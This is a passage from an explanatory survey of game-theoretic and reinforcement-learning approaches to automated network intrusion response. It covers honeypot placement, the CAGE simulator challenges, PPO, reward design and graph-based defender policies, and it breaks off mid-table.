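An attacker can also exploit a threshold. In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, Hammar and Stadler (2023) let the attacker choose when to start and stop an intrusion. The attacker sees all of the defender's alerts and actions, so it can calculate how strongly the defender believes an intrusion is under way and attack when that belief is low.

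The defender then has to replace the fixed 1% chance of an intrusion with the probability that this attacker would strike at this moment, which depends on the attacker's strategy. That strategy depends on the defender's belief, so the defender has to work out the strategy and the belief together.

Hammar and Stadler use a form of fictitious play to learn each side's best reply. Thresholds make these replies easier to learn, and the method outperformed an existing algorithm on the same problem. A later version of their paper, included in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), proves that the best replies have thresholds. However, the attacker adapts only its timing and follows a fixed script once inside.

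The model is a one-sided partially observable stochastic game: the state is hidden from the defender but not from the attacker. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) defines the value of a defender's policy π in such a game as its expected return against the worst possible attacker strategy σ:

V(π) = min over σ of E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each step. The value of the game is the highest V(π) that any defender policy can achieve.

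In a one-sided game, the attacker knows the state and what the defender has seen, so the defender needs only a belief about the state. If both sides had private information, the defender would also need a belief about the attacker's belief, a belief about the attacker's belief about the defender's belief, and so on.

Assuming a fully informed attacker is also cautious. In a zero-sum game, a policy that guarantees a certain return against such an attacker guarantees at least as much against one who knows less. But the assumption can make the defender undervalue secrets. *Scalable Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games with Limited Partial Observability* (Horák, 2020) gives the example of a poker player whose opponent offers money to see the player's cards. A player who assumes that the opponent already knows the cards will take the money.

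### Closing in on the value of the game

Heuristic search value iteration is a common way to solve one-sided games. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value at every belief and narrows the gap between them.

The lower bound comes from policies the defender could follow. The value a fixed policy guarantees is a straight line when plotted against the belief, and the program uses the highest of these lines at each point. The upper bound comes from beliefs at which the program already has an upper limit on the value. Because the value curve is convex, a straight line between two such limits can't be below the curve.

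Each pass begins at the defender's starting belief. The program computes both sides' best mixed strategies for the current step by linear programming, using the bounds to estimate the value of the rest of the game. It then moves to a possible next belief where the gap between the bounds is still too wide and repeats the calculation. On the way back, it tightens both bounds. It stops when the gap at the starting belief is small enough to guarantee that the defender's policy is close to the best.

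### Moving decoys in an intruder's path

*Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to lateral movement. An intruder starts on one machine and tries to reach a target, incurring a penalty for each link it crosses. The defender places a decoy, or honeypot, on one link, which increases the penalty for crossing that link.

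The intruder chooses a complete path without knowing where the decoy is. If the path misses the decoy, the intruder reaches the target and the game ends. If it hits the decoy, the defender finds out and can move the decoy, while the intruder keeps the machines it has taken and can choose a new path. The defender cannot remove the intruder, who always reaches the target eventually, so it can only increase the effort the intruder needs to get there.

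The defender doesn't know which machines the intruder holds, so its belief covers every possible set of them. A network with n machines has 2ⁿ⁻² + 1 states, where a single state represents every case in which the intruder has reached the target. That is 513 states for 11 machines and 32,769 for 17. The program also has to evaluate every path from every state, and the original method ran out of memory on half of the 11-machine networks in the test.

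Horák and colleagues therefore keep only the probability that the intruder holds each machine. This loses information about which machines are compromised together. If two servers each have a 50% chance of being compromised, the intruder might hold exactly one of them, or either both or neither. The program assumes whichever combination is worst for the defender, so it never overstates what the defender can achieve.

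The compact method handled 17 machines with less than a gigabyte of memory. On networks of 5 to 10 machines, where it could be compared with the original method, it lost at most about 1% of the value. Whether the loss stays that small on larger networks is unknown.

In his thesis, Horák adds the double oracle algorithm, which starts with a few paths and decoy placements and includes another only if it would help one side. With two decoys, it solved most of the randomly generated 24-machine networks, averaging less than 20 minutes on those it solved.

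He also tried the method on a company network that a security expert had supplied as an example. Each server had identical copies, one of which could serve as a decoy while the others did the real work. The cheapest route to the target cost the intruder 50 units of time without decoys:

| Copies of each server | Time to solve | Intruder's cost with one decoy | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 minutes | 69.4 | 38.8% |
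| 3 | 99 minutes | 63.3 | 26.6% |

With more copies, the intruder is more likely to pick a real server, so the decoy helps less. The larger network had 52 nodes and 504 links, and the full belief would have covered more than 10¹⁵ states. However, the costs were assumed, and the comparison was with using no decoy, so it is unclear how much of the gain a simpler rule, such as choosing the decoy at random, would have achieved.

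Nguemkam, Anwar and colleagues (2024) try to shrink the problem further in *Optimal Honeypot Allocation Using Core Attack Graph in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*. They report that the same kind of search, combined with what they call a core attack graph, can handle larger networks without losing solution quality.

These decoys also avoid much of the difficulty with uncertain alarms. Legitimate users normally know where the decoys are, so anyone who touches one is probably an intruder, and the model treats the alarm as certain. Horák leaves ordinary, unreliable detectors to future work.

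### Learning with a wrong model of the game

All these methods start from a model that somebody has to supply and that may be wrong. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. Researchers first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware, and many organisations responded as they would to ransomware. But it was designed to destroy data, and the mistake delayed effective responses.

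In this game, the hidden state is the number of compromised servers. The attacker tries to compromise one more at each step, and the defender can restore them all, but doing so interrupts service. The defender may be unsure how likely an attack is to succeed, how many users are on the network or how far ahead the attacker plans. The defender starts with a list of candidate models, called conjectures, and a probability for each.

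After every observation, the defender raises the probability of the conjectures under which it was likely and lowers that of the others. This is the same kind of update as in the opening server example, applied to models instead of states. The defender then picks a conjecture at random according to these probabilities and works out what the attacker would do if it were true. It looks a few steps ahead, estimates the loss after that using a simple base policy, and takes the action with the lowest expected loss.

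Hammar and colleagues prove that, if the network stops changing, the probability concentrates on the conjectures that best fit the observations, even if the true model isn't on the list. The two sides' behaviour may never settle, but if it does, it reaches a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its planning limits and its best-fitting conjectures. Because those conjectures can be wrong, a Berk-Nash equilibrium guarantees less than an ordinary equilibrium.

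They also bound how far the resulting policy can be from the best one if the conjecture correctly predicts the next few steps. The bound is loose. With a discount factor of 0.9, the defender would have to look 29 steps ahead before the guaranteed error became smaller than that of the base policy, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Most of the tests used a simulator built from about 100,000 alert measurements on a cyber range with 64 servers. Given two possible values for each, the defender took 5 steps to identify how far ahead the attacker planned and 18 to identify the number of users. When the number of users changed at every step, the defender never settled on an answer. It performed worse as its conjecture moved further from the truth.

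Learning took between 7 minutes and more than 3 hours, depending on the number of conjectures, while fictitious play took about 80 hours. Hammar and colleagues caution against a direct comparison, because fictitious play searches for a different kind of equilibrium and assumes a correct model.

The learning defender was also compared with Snort on the cyber range. Until step 50, halfway through the scenario, a medium-priority alert was three times more likely to come from the attacker than from an ordinary user. After that, the ratio was reversed. Blocking only high-priority alerts let Snort spare most users but missed more attacks, while blocking medium-priority alerts as well stopped more attacks but also more users. The learning defender did well at both stopping attacks and sparing users because it adjusted after the change.

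The defender's list contained only two models, the one that was correct before the change and the one that was correct after it. The test therefore shows that the defender can switch between known models, but gives little evidence of how it would cope if both were wrong. The attacker also attacked at every step and never adapted.

A defender can't always correct a wrong model by collecting more observations. If ransomware and destructive malware produced the same alerts, both explanations would fit equally well however long the defender watched, even though the two attacks might require different responses. The defender would need another kind of evidence to tell them apart.

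## How does a defender learn from simulated attacks?

Even a small network can have too many states for anyone to compute the best policy. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, estimate that a simulated company network of 11 machines has about 10³⁹ states, because each state includes the services running on every machine and what the attacker knows about them. Reinforcement learning avoids this computation by training the defender on thousands of simulated attacks.

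Much of this research uses the CAGE Challenges, public competitions that defence laboratories of allied countries run on a simulator called CybORG. The first ran from August 2021 to February 2022 and the second from April to July 2022, according to the organisers' page, TTCP's *CAGE Challenge*. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group reports that entries rose from 4 to 20.

### The factory network

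The second challenge, CAGE 2, takes place on a factory's network of 13 machines. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes it in detail. Firewalls divide the network into three subnets. The first has five user machines. The second has three enterprise servers and the machine the defender works from. The third has three ordinary machines and the operational server, which the factory can't run without.

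The attacker starts with administrator access to one user machine, and the defender can't remove it from that machine. To reach the operational server, the attacker has to take over another user machine and then two of the enterprise servers. On each machine it scans for services, exploits one of them and then gains administrator access. Once it controls the operational server, it can disrupt the factory at every step.

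One scripted attacker, B-line, is given the network's layout and takes the shortest path to its target. Another, Meander, isn't given the layout and tries to take over every machine in one subnet before moving to the next. A third script does nothing, which tests whether the defender leaves a healthy network alone.

At each step the defender sees 52 bits, four for each machine, indicating any scan or exploit and the attacker's apparent access. Some attacks go undetected, and simulated users cause false alarms. The defender can do nothing, monitor the whole network, or take one of 11 actions on one of the 13 machines, which makes 145 choices. The 11 actions are analysing the machine, removing malicious programs, restoring the machine from a clean copy, and setting up any of eight types of decoy service. Removal works only if the attacker doesn't yet have administrator access, while restoration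 always works. Because the sets of bits and choices are fixed, adding a fourteenth machine would require a new policy, a problem that graph-based policies try to solve.

The reward for each step is:

R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − c − 10d

Here h and s are the numbers of ordinary machines and servers, respectively, on which the attacker has administrator access. The −1 excludes the machine the attacker starts with. The variable c is 1 if the defender restores a machine, d is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server, and each is 0 otherwise. The best possible return is zero.

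### Proximal policy optimisation

The top six entries in CAGE 2 all used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the general-purpose method that Hammar and Stadler compared with their thresholds. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* for tasks such as simulated robot walking and Atari games.

The policy is a neural network that takes the 52 bits and gives a probability for each of the 145 actions. With two hidden layers of 64 units, a common size, it has about 17,000 adjustable weights. Before training, the defender acts more or less at random.

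Training begins with a batch of runs under the current policy. Le and Stadler used 400 batches of 100 runs, with 100 steps per run, so their defender went through 40,000 simulated attacks. At each step, the program records the observation, the action, the reward and the probability that the policy gave the action.

It then estimates how good each action was. A second neural network, the critic, predicts the return from the rest of the run. The action's advantage is the difference between how things went and what the critic predicted. Looking one step ahead, it is:

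Â = R + γV(next) − V(now)

V is the critic's prediction and γ is the discount factor. Suppose an alert appears on an enterprise server and the critic predicts −20. The defender removes a malicious program from the server, loses 0.1 points in that step because the attacker holds a user machine, and the critic's prediction rises to −16. With γ at 0.99, the advantage is −0.1 − 15.84 + 20, or about 4. PPO usually adds the same difference calculated at later steps, with shrinking weights, because an action such as placing a decoy may help only several steps later.

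Finally, the program adjusts the policy's weights to increase the average of this quantity over the batch:

L = min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â)

The ratio ρ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is usually 0.2. If the old policy chose the removal with a probability of 10% and its advantage was 4, the calculation is:

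| New probability | ρ | ρÂ | Clipped value | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 12% | 1.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The program gains nothing by raising this action's probability above 12%. For an action with a negative advantage, it gains nothing by cutting the probability below 8%. But if an update raises a bad action's probability to 15%, the minimum keeps the full penalty, so training still pushes the probability back down.

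The limit matters because the program goes over each batch several times, using advantages that describe the old policy. If the policy changes too much, those advantages no longer apply. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2, and −0.39 with no limit.

The program then discards the batch and collects new runs with the updated policy. If the removal kept a positive advantage and its probability rose by a fifth each time, it would pass 50% after nine updates.

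### One policy for each attacker

A defender that trains against one attacker may do badly against another. Mindrake, the team that won the first challenge, therefore trained two policies with PPO, one against the B-line attacker and one against the Meander attacker. The team then trained a third policy, the controller, against an attacker chosen at random from the two (Foley, Hicks and colleagues, 2022, *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*). At every step, the controller picks which of the two specialised policies acts.

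During training, the two specialists also received a bonus for trying actions with uncertain outcomes. The bonus encouraged them to explore and improved the B-line specialist's score by a factor of nearly two.

The organisers ran the winning defender 1,000 times in each setting:

| Attacker | 30 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −2.83 | −3.56 | −8.09 |
| Meander | −2.66 | −3.22 | −4.58 |
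| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A score of −8.09 is roughly what the defender would get by restoring eight machines, or by leaving the attacker in control of one enterprise server for eight steps. The defender loses 10 points for each step in which the attacker disrupts the operational server, plus 1 point for the attacker's control of it, so one such step would bring a run's score to −11 or lower. The attacker therefore disrupted the server in fewer than one step per run on average.

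Foley and colleagues go further and say that on average the server is never compromised. The average score alone can't establish that. It would still be −8.09 if 950 of the 1,000 runs had lost 3.25 points each and the other 50 had lost 100 each, and a company would care a great deal about those 50 runs.

In a separate evaluation, each specialist did much worse against the other's attacker, so the defence needed a controller to choose between them. The B-line specialist scored −10.80 against B-line but −61.05 against Meander, and the Meander specialist scored −7.06 against Meander but −38.52 against B-line. With the controller, the scores were −11.01 against B-line and −5.84 against Meander, about as good as when the program always knew which attacker it faced. Choosing a specialist at random gave −41.68 and −33.52, respectively. The controller had met both attackers in training, though, so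 these scores are weak evidence of how it would handle a third.

### Learning with handwritten rules

CAGE 2 gave the defender many more actions than the first challenge. The winning team, CardiffUni, also used specialised policies with a controller, but Kiely and colleagues list its entry as including handwritten rules. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) describes the winner as a hand-engineered PPO policy that chose from 36 actions instead of 145, began with forced moves and prepared decoys early.

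Rules can help because a policy may take a long time to learn what an engineer already knows. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) reports that plain PPO sometimes placed the same decoy twice on a machine or chose a weak one. In its baseline agent, the policy therefore chooses only the machine, and a fixed rule picks the most effective decoy for that machine.

Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, whose entry came second, give results for simpler defenders that put the scores in perspective. These are the average returns over 100 steps:

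| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −1,134 | −972 |
| Acts at random | −727 | −566 |
| Restores machines by a fixed rule | −184 | −193 |
| Plain PPO | −30 | −22 |
| Second place (Wolk and colleagues) | −11.5 | −19.5 |
| Winner (CardiffUni) | −13.8 | −16.6 |
| PPO with full visibility | −14.9 | −15.2 |
| Le and Stadler's later method | −12.8 | −11.6 |

The second-placed defender combined 37 PPO policies by voting. It scored better than the winner, CardiffUni, against the B-line attacker, but the ranking used total scores across all run lengths and attackers, and CardiffUni's total was higher (−54.57 to −57.14).

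The defender with full visibility had no false alarms or missed attacks, and Wolk and colleagues assumed it knew which attacker it faced. It still did no better overall than the winner. They attribute this to the attackers' predictability, since B-line follows a fixed path that a defender can learn to anticipate without good alerts. CAGE 2 is therefore a weaker test of acting on uncertain alarms than it appears.

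Le and Stadler's method uses the belief described in the previous section. A belief over 10³⁹ states is too large to store, so the method keeps a limited number of guesses about the full state. After each action, it runs guesses forward in the simulator and keeps those that produce the observation the defender actually received. It then picks one of the remaining guesses at random and gives it to a PPO policy as if it were the true state.

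This improved the score against Meander by 5 points, but by less than 1 point against B-line. Part of the gain may come from an easier task, because Le and Stadler trained a separate policy for each attacker, while CardiffUni's defender had to work out which one it was facing. The guesses also depend on a simulator that includes the attacker's script, which a real defender wouldn't have.

### What the trained defenders do

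Kiely and colleagues compared how often the CAGE 2 entries used each action. The top three scored similarly but used quite different strategies. CardiffUni's defender relied on analysing machines and removing the attacker before it could gain administrator access. The second and third entries mostly set up decoys.

Decoys work well in CAGE 2 because they waste the attacker's time. The defender needs one step to set one up, and the attacker usually needs at least two to find out that it is fake. No entry had a perfect score against either active attacker, partly because an exploit occasionally gives administrator access immediately, before the defender can remove the attacker.

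The winner used more decoys in short runs and more analysis and removal in long ones. Of the two attackers, the second-placed defender met B-line mainly with a decoy called Femitter, but used a wider range of decoys and restored more machines against Meander.

Femitter makes sense as a choice because it is the only decoy that works on two of the three enterprise servers, including the one that leads to the operational server, according to the tables in *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024). But Emerson and colleagues also found a bug that made Femitter decoys impossible to remove, even though restoring a machine should delete its decoys. The bug may explain some of Femitter's popularity.

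The simulator had other bugs. The defender's observations missed many attacks on certain machines, and only some types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty. A learned policy adapts to such mistakes along with the rest of the simulator's behaviour. After the bugs were fixed, the baseline agent in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* could no longer match its earlier results, though it could when retrained on the competition version.

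Counts of actions don't show whether a defender acted on the right machine at the right time, as Kiely and colleagues acknowledge. For example, almost all the entries scored zero against the attacker that does nothing, which means they restored no machines. They could still have removed harmless programs throughout the run, because the reward doesn't penalise removal. On a real network, users could lose unsaved work when those programs are removed.

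### How a better score can hide a worse defence

The CAGE reward is *dense*, meaning it gives the defender points or penalties for many events, so the defender gets some feedback at almost every step. A *sparse* reward depends on only one or two outcomes. Designers often prefer dense rewards because a program can learn from them sooner, but the designers then have to decide how bad each event is compared with the others.

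Those comparisons can encourage a defender to let an attacker get further into the network. In CAGE 2, a defender loses one point for restoring a machine, the same as for leaving a user machine in the attacker's hands for ten steps. If an attacker retakes the same user machine every five steps, a defender who restores it each time loses 20 points over 100 steps. A defender who leaves the machine alone loses 10 points, plus 5 more if the attacker uses it to reach an enterprise server and holds that server for five steps. The second defender still scores better, at −15 against −20.

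Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, tested whether sparse rewards avoid this problem. They compared the usual dense rewards with three sparse ones. In their version of CAGE 2, these were:

- **Sparse positive:** +1 for each step in which no machine is compromised and the attacker is still confined to the user subnet.
- **Sparse negative:** −1 for each step in which the attacker disrupts the operational server.
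- **Sparse positive-negative:** both of these.

Returns from different rewards aren't comparable, so Bates and colleagues also needed a measure that doesn't depend on the reward. Their ground-truth score is the number of compromised machines during a step or at its end, whichever is higher, so a lower score is better. If the attacker holds three machines and the defender then restores one, an ordinary simulator reports two at the end of the step, but the ground-truth score is three.

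The first tests used Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator, with networks of 2 to 50 machines in a line. The attacker struck on 90% of its turns, and every attack succeeded. Bates and colleagues trained 25 defenders for each setting and ran each one 1,000 times. They also varied whether the attacker or the defender moved first, because real attackers don't take turns.

Averaged over all the network sizes and turn orders, PPO defenders that could use decoys had these ground-truth scores:

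| Reward | Compromised machines |
|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 |
| Dense, with penalties for actions | 6.21 |
| Dense, without penalties for actions | 6.29 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 |

On the largest network, when the attacker moved first, all 25 defenders trained with each of the two best rewards, both sparse, reached the theoretical optimum of 0.90, while none trained with a dense reward did. When the turn order was random, every reward did much worse on this network, but sparse positive-negative was still the best, with 18 compromised machines compared with 31 or 32 for the dense rewards. The same two sparse rewards also performed best with DQN, a method that estimates the value of each action and usually takes the action with the highest value.

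The sparse positive reward's advantage probably doesn't come from its resemblance to the measure, although both are about keeping machines uncompromised. The dense reward without action penalties, which subtracts one point per compromised machine, is even closer to the measure and did much worse. The advantage doesn't come from using positive numbers either, since subtracting a constant from the sparse positive reward so that it was never above zero made little difference.

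Sparse rewards often fail because a program may never reach the rewarded outcome by chance. This is less of a problem in network defence, where each run starts with a clean or nearly clean network and the defender receives the sparse positive reward immediately. With a sparse negative reward, however, the defender receives less information to learn from as it gets better at preventing the bad outcome.

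The results on CAGE 2 were less one-sided. Bates and colleagues used MiniCAGE, a corrected and much faster version of the simulator, and trained PPO defenders against B-line:

| Result | Default dense reward | Sparse positive reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CAGE score per step | −0.99 | −1.37 |
| Median CAGE score per step | −1.09 | −0.97 |
| Ground-truth score | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| Ground-truth score in the worst 5% of cases | 2.02 | 3.11 |
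| Administrator takeovers of user machines per run | 4.20 | 20.64 |
| Administrator takeovers of enterprise servers per run | 21.80 | 1.31 |
| Administrator takeovers of the operational server per run | 8.12 | 0.33 |
| Disruptions of the operational server per run | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Restorations per run | 85.6 | 66.3 |

The default reward produced the better defender by mean CAGE score, but that defender let the attacker take over enterprise servers almost 17 times as often and the operational server almost 25 times as often. The ground-truth scores barely reflect this difference because they count a user machine and the operational server equally.

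The two defenders restored different machines. Under the sparse reward, 63 of the 66 restorations were on user machines, which kept the attacker near its starting point. Under the default reward, 57 of the 86 were on enterprise servers. This fits the penalties, since the penalty for an enterprise server in one step equals the penalty for a user machine over ten steps.

Which defender is better depends on what the company most wants to prevent. The defender trained with the default reward allowed fewer disruptions and did better in the worst cases, so a factory that cared only about staying open might prefer it. The defender trained with the sparse reward looks much safer against an intruder like Volt Typhoon, who wants lasting access to important machines and may not disrupt anything for years. Bates and colleagues suggest that the defender may learn from the default reward to sacrifice enterprise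 servers and keep the attacker stuck near its target, a strategy they consider untenable on a real network.

None of these defenders did especially well on CAGE 2, however. A mean of −0.99 per step is about −99 over a run, while CardiffUni's winner lost about 14 points against the same attacker on the original simulator. Bates and colleagues didn't tune the training settings, and their default-reward defenders lost about 86 points per run on restorations alone. A better-trained defender might score well on the default reward without giving up the enterprise servers, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the reward from the effects of incomplete learning.

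## How do learned defenders cope with large and changing networks?

Company networks change all the time as staff join, laptops break and servers move. A CAGE 2 policy can't adapt to these changes, because its neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. A new machine would add 4 bits to the defender's observations and 11 actions to its options, and the trained policy has no weights for them.

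Designers can reserve slots for future machines and fill them with zeros until those machines are added. But the policy still identifies a machine only by its position in the list. If the same four bits always describe the same server during training, the policy learns how to respond to that server and will respond the same way to any machine that later takes its position.

Wolk and colleagues measured the damage in 2022 by moving their CAGE 2 defenders to slightly altered networks without retraining them. These are the total scores of their second-placed entry, over both attackers and all three run lengths:

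| Network | Total score |
|---|---|
| Original | −57 |
| Four user machines swap places | −166 |
| Two enterprise servers swap places | −172 |
| Extra attack paths from user machines to enterprise servers | −71 |

After either swap, the network had the same structure as in training, with a few labels exchanged. Swapping the servers probably did so much harm because each decoy works only on certain operating systems. The defender kept setting up the decoys it had learned for one server on the other, where they were no use. A simple rule that restores machines scored about the same on every network, but its score of roughly −824 was still far behind.

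Wolk and colleagues consider the extra paths the most realistic change, because a company usually knows what its machines run but may not know every route between them. That change made the score only 25% worse, but larger changes can ruin a policy. In *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024) randomised the layout of the user and enterprise subnets before every run. The winning CardiffUni defender's average return against B-line over 100 steps fell from −13.7 to −429.

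### Treating the network as a graph

A graph-based policy replaces the list with a map. Each machine is a node, each connection between machines is an edge, and each node carries a few numbers that describe the machine, such as whether it has raised an alert. The policy then updates every node's numbers using those of its neighbours, which researchers call message passing. Nyberg and Johnson (2024), in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*, use an update of this form:

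h′(v) = h(v) + f(h(v), max g(h(u)))

Here h(v) is the list of numbers for machine v, and the maximum is over its neighbours u. The functions f and g are small neural networks adjusted during training.

Suppose the network is an office laptop connected to a file server. Each machine starts with a single number, which is 1 if it has raised an alert and 0 if it hasn't. For simplicity, let g leave a number unchanged and let f take half of the neighbours' maximum. If only the laptop has raised an alert, its number stays at 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, while the server's becomes 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The server's number now reflects the laptop's alert, although the server has raised none.

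The policy next gives each machine a score, s, and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = e^s(v) / Σ e^s(u)

The sum covers every machine in the network. If the score is twice the machine's number, the laptop scores 2 and the server 1, so the policy acts on the laptop with 73% probability and on the server with 27%. Another function then scores the possible actions on the chosen machine.

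If a printer is connected to the laptop, the printer's number after one round is also 0.5, and the probabilities become 58% for the laptop and 21% each for the server and the printer. The policy needs no new weights, because the same functions apply to every machine. The order of the machines makes no difference either, since the largest of several numbers is the same in any order.

Each round carries information across one connection, so an alert three connections away takes three rounds to affect a machine's numbers. Too many rounds can make the numbers for different machines so similar that the policy can't distinguish the machines.

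Giving up the list sometimes means losing useful information contained in a machine's position. Nyberg and Johnson had to take decoys away from their defender because position was the only clue to a machine's operating system. Designers could add the operating system to each node's numbers if they know it.

### Tests on unfamiliar networks

Nyberg and Johnson trained their graph policy on a version of CAGE 2 with 13 machines, then tested it on seven versions with 10 to 16 machines. They count 16 machines in the original network, apparently because they include its three routers. For comparison, they trained a separate fixed-length policy for each size.

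The best graph policy's total score averaged −113 over the seven networks, none of which it had been trained on, compared with −78 for the specially trained policies and −2,104 for untrained ones. It therefore scored only slightly worse than the specially trained policies relative to its lead over the untrained ones, although scores varied widely and untrained policies are a very weak baseline. On two of the networks, graph policies sometimes finished a run without any penalty, which the specially trained policies never did.

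In this experiment, the graph policy took about 40 minutes to train, while the seven fixed-length policies took about 4 minutes each, or 28 minutes in total. The graph policy's practical advantage is that it can keep working when the network changes, before anyone has updated the simulator and retrained a policy.

King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, set a harder test. They trained each policy on one randomly generated network in the Yawning Titan simulator and tested it on 50 others of the same size. On their scale, 1 means that the attacker never took a machine:

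| Policy | 10 machines | 20 machines | 40 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length list | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Graph, nearby machines only | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Graph, with a network summary | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.996 |

The network summary is a list of numbers that combines information from all the machines. It lets the policy compare a problem on one machine with a worse one in a distant part of the network.

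Surprisingly, both graph policies did best on the largest networks. King and colleagues suggest that a larger network produces more varied situations during training, so the policy has to learn a more general strategy. They also tested policies trained on 40-machine networks on networks of other sizes. The policy with the summary stayed almost perfect up to 50 machines but then declined faster than the one without it.

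If variety in training helps, designers can supply more of it. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) describes training a graph policy on many network layouts and against many attackers, while aiming to sample as few layouts as possible.

On the original CAGE 2 network, King and colleagues' policy with the summary had a total score of −60, slightly worse than CardiffUni's −55. When they reordered every machine in the list, the scores of both graph policies changed by less than 2%. A third policy, which used message passing but then joined the nodes' numbers into a fixed-length list, scored −1,951 after the reordering, almost as badly as acting at random. A graph therefore helps with reordering only if every step after message passing is also independent of the order.

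Adding one machine to CAGE 2 made little difference to either graph policy. Removing an enterprise server worsened the performance of the policy without the summary, which rarely defended the user subnet and could not identify when to switch to defending it. Both policies struggled when eight more user machines joined the network.

### Five defenders on a military network

CAGE 4, which TTCP released in 2024, generates a new network for every run. The setting is a military base that coordinates drone patrols. The attacker starts in a contractor's undefended network and tries to spread into seven other zones. Two deployed networks, A and B, each have a restricted zone and an operational zone, with one defender per zone. A fifth defender covers all three zones at headquarters. Each zone randomly gets 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user machines.

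The defenders observe only their own zones. Some can send each other 8-bit messages, which allow 256 different signals, so they can't share everything they know. They can also block traffic between zones.

A simulated user on every machine does local work or connects to servers. The users occasionally cause false alarms and sometimes let the attacker in by opening a phishing email. The defenders lose points when users can't work, when users connect to a compromised service, and when the attacker disrupts the base's operations.

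The penalty for interrupting a user's work depends on the phase of the mission. At first, all zones have the same low priority. Then network A carries out a mission, followed by network B. During A's mission, the defenders lose 10 points instead of 1 each time a user in A's operational zone tries to do local work and can't. Restoring a machine takes five steps, during which its user can't work. Restoring a machine in that zone therefore loses the defenders at most 5 points for interrupted work before the mission, but up to 50 during it.

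### Separate policies or a shared one

The simplest way to train five defenders is to treat them as separate learners. King and colleagues did this with their graph policy, which placed fifth in the competition and was the highest-ranked entry without handwritten rules. The policy decided whether to block traffic between two zones by combining the numbers for the nodes at both ends of the connection.

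Separate training has a weakness in CAGE 4 because all five defenders receive the same reward. A defender that acts correctly still loses points when an intruder breaks into another defender's zone, and training may then discourage its good actions. One possible remedy is shared training, in which the critic uses data from the whole network while the policies learn, but each policy still acts on observations from its own zones.

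*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) compared defenders that shared a critic with defenders that had separate critics. Those with the shared critic did better in training but worse in testing, where they averaged −246, compared with −180 for the others. Singh and colleagues suggest that the policies couldn't make good use of the shared information once they had to act on their own.

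Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, instead gave each defender a reward that depended only on its own zones. They also reduced its choices to five general actions: do nothing, check the machine that looks least compromised, remove the intruder from the machine that looks most compromised, restore that machine, or place a decoy on it. The policy picks an action using a graph network's 70-number summary of the defender's zones.

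A fixed rule then finds the machine. One with alerts about both a malicious program and a malicious connection ranks as the most compromised, followed by one with only the program alert and then one with only the connection alert. Neither the summary nor the set of actions depends on the number of machines, so a single policy can defend every zone. Dudman and Bull ran each type of defender 100 times for 500 steps:

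| Defender | Average return |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | −6,650 |
| PPO with the zone-by-zone reward | −6,300 |
| Acts at random | −5,150 |
| Ordinary PPO | −2,825 |
| Separate graph policies | −2,773 |
| One graph policy for all zones | −2,048 |

The single graph policy may have done best because it learned from experience in every zone. Both kinds of graph defender acted in 6–7% of steps, while ordinary PPO acted in about a third. On a real network, the graph defenders would therefore cause far fewer interruptions.

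The fixed rule also limits these defenders. It uses only the current alerts, so if an intruder raises none, the defender can hit them only by luck. If several machines look equally compromised, the rule picks the first in the list, which brings back some of the dependence on order that the graph was supposed to remove.

### A master policy and its skills

Singh and colleagues also divide each defender's work by task. A master policy chooses a skill, and a separate policy for that skill picks the action and the machine. The investigation skill analyses machines and sets up decoys. The recovery skill removes malicious programs or restores machines, and the traffic-control skill blocks or allows traffic between zones.

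Training the master and the skills together worked badly, because a master can't learn when to use a skill that doesn't work yet. Singh and colleagues therefore trained the skills first, under a handwritten master rule that chose recovery if a machine showed signs of compromise and investigation otherwise. They then froze the skills and trained a master policy to replace the rule. They left traffic control out of their main tests because blocking traffic penalised users and did little to stop attackers, who mostly stayed within their own zones.

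These are the averages per run:

| Defender | Clean machines | Useful recoveries | Needless recoveries | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 77% | 10.5 | 28.0 | −180 |
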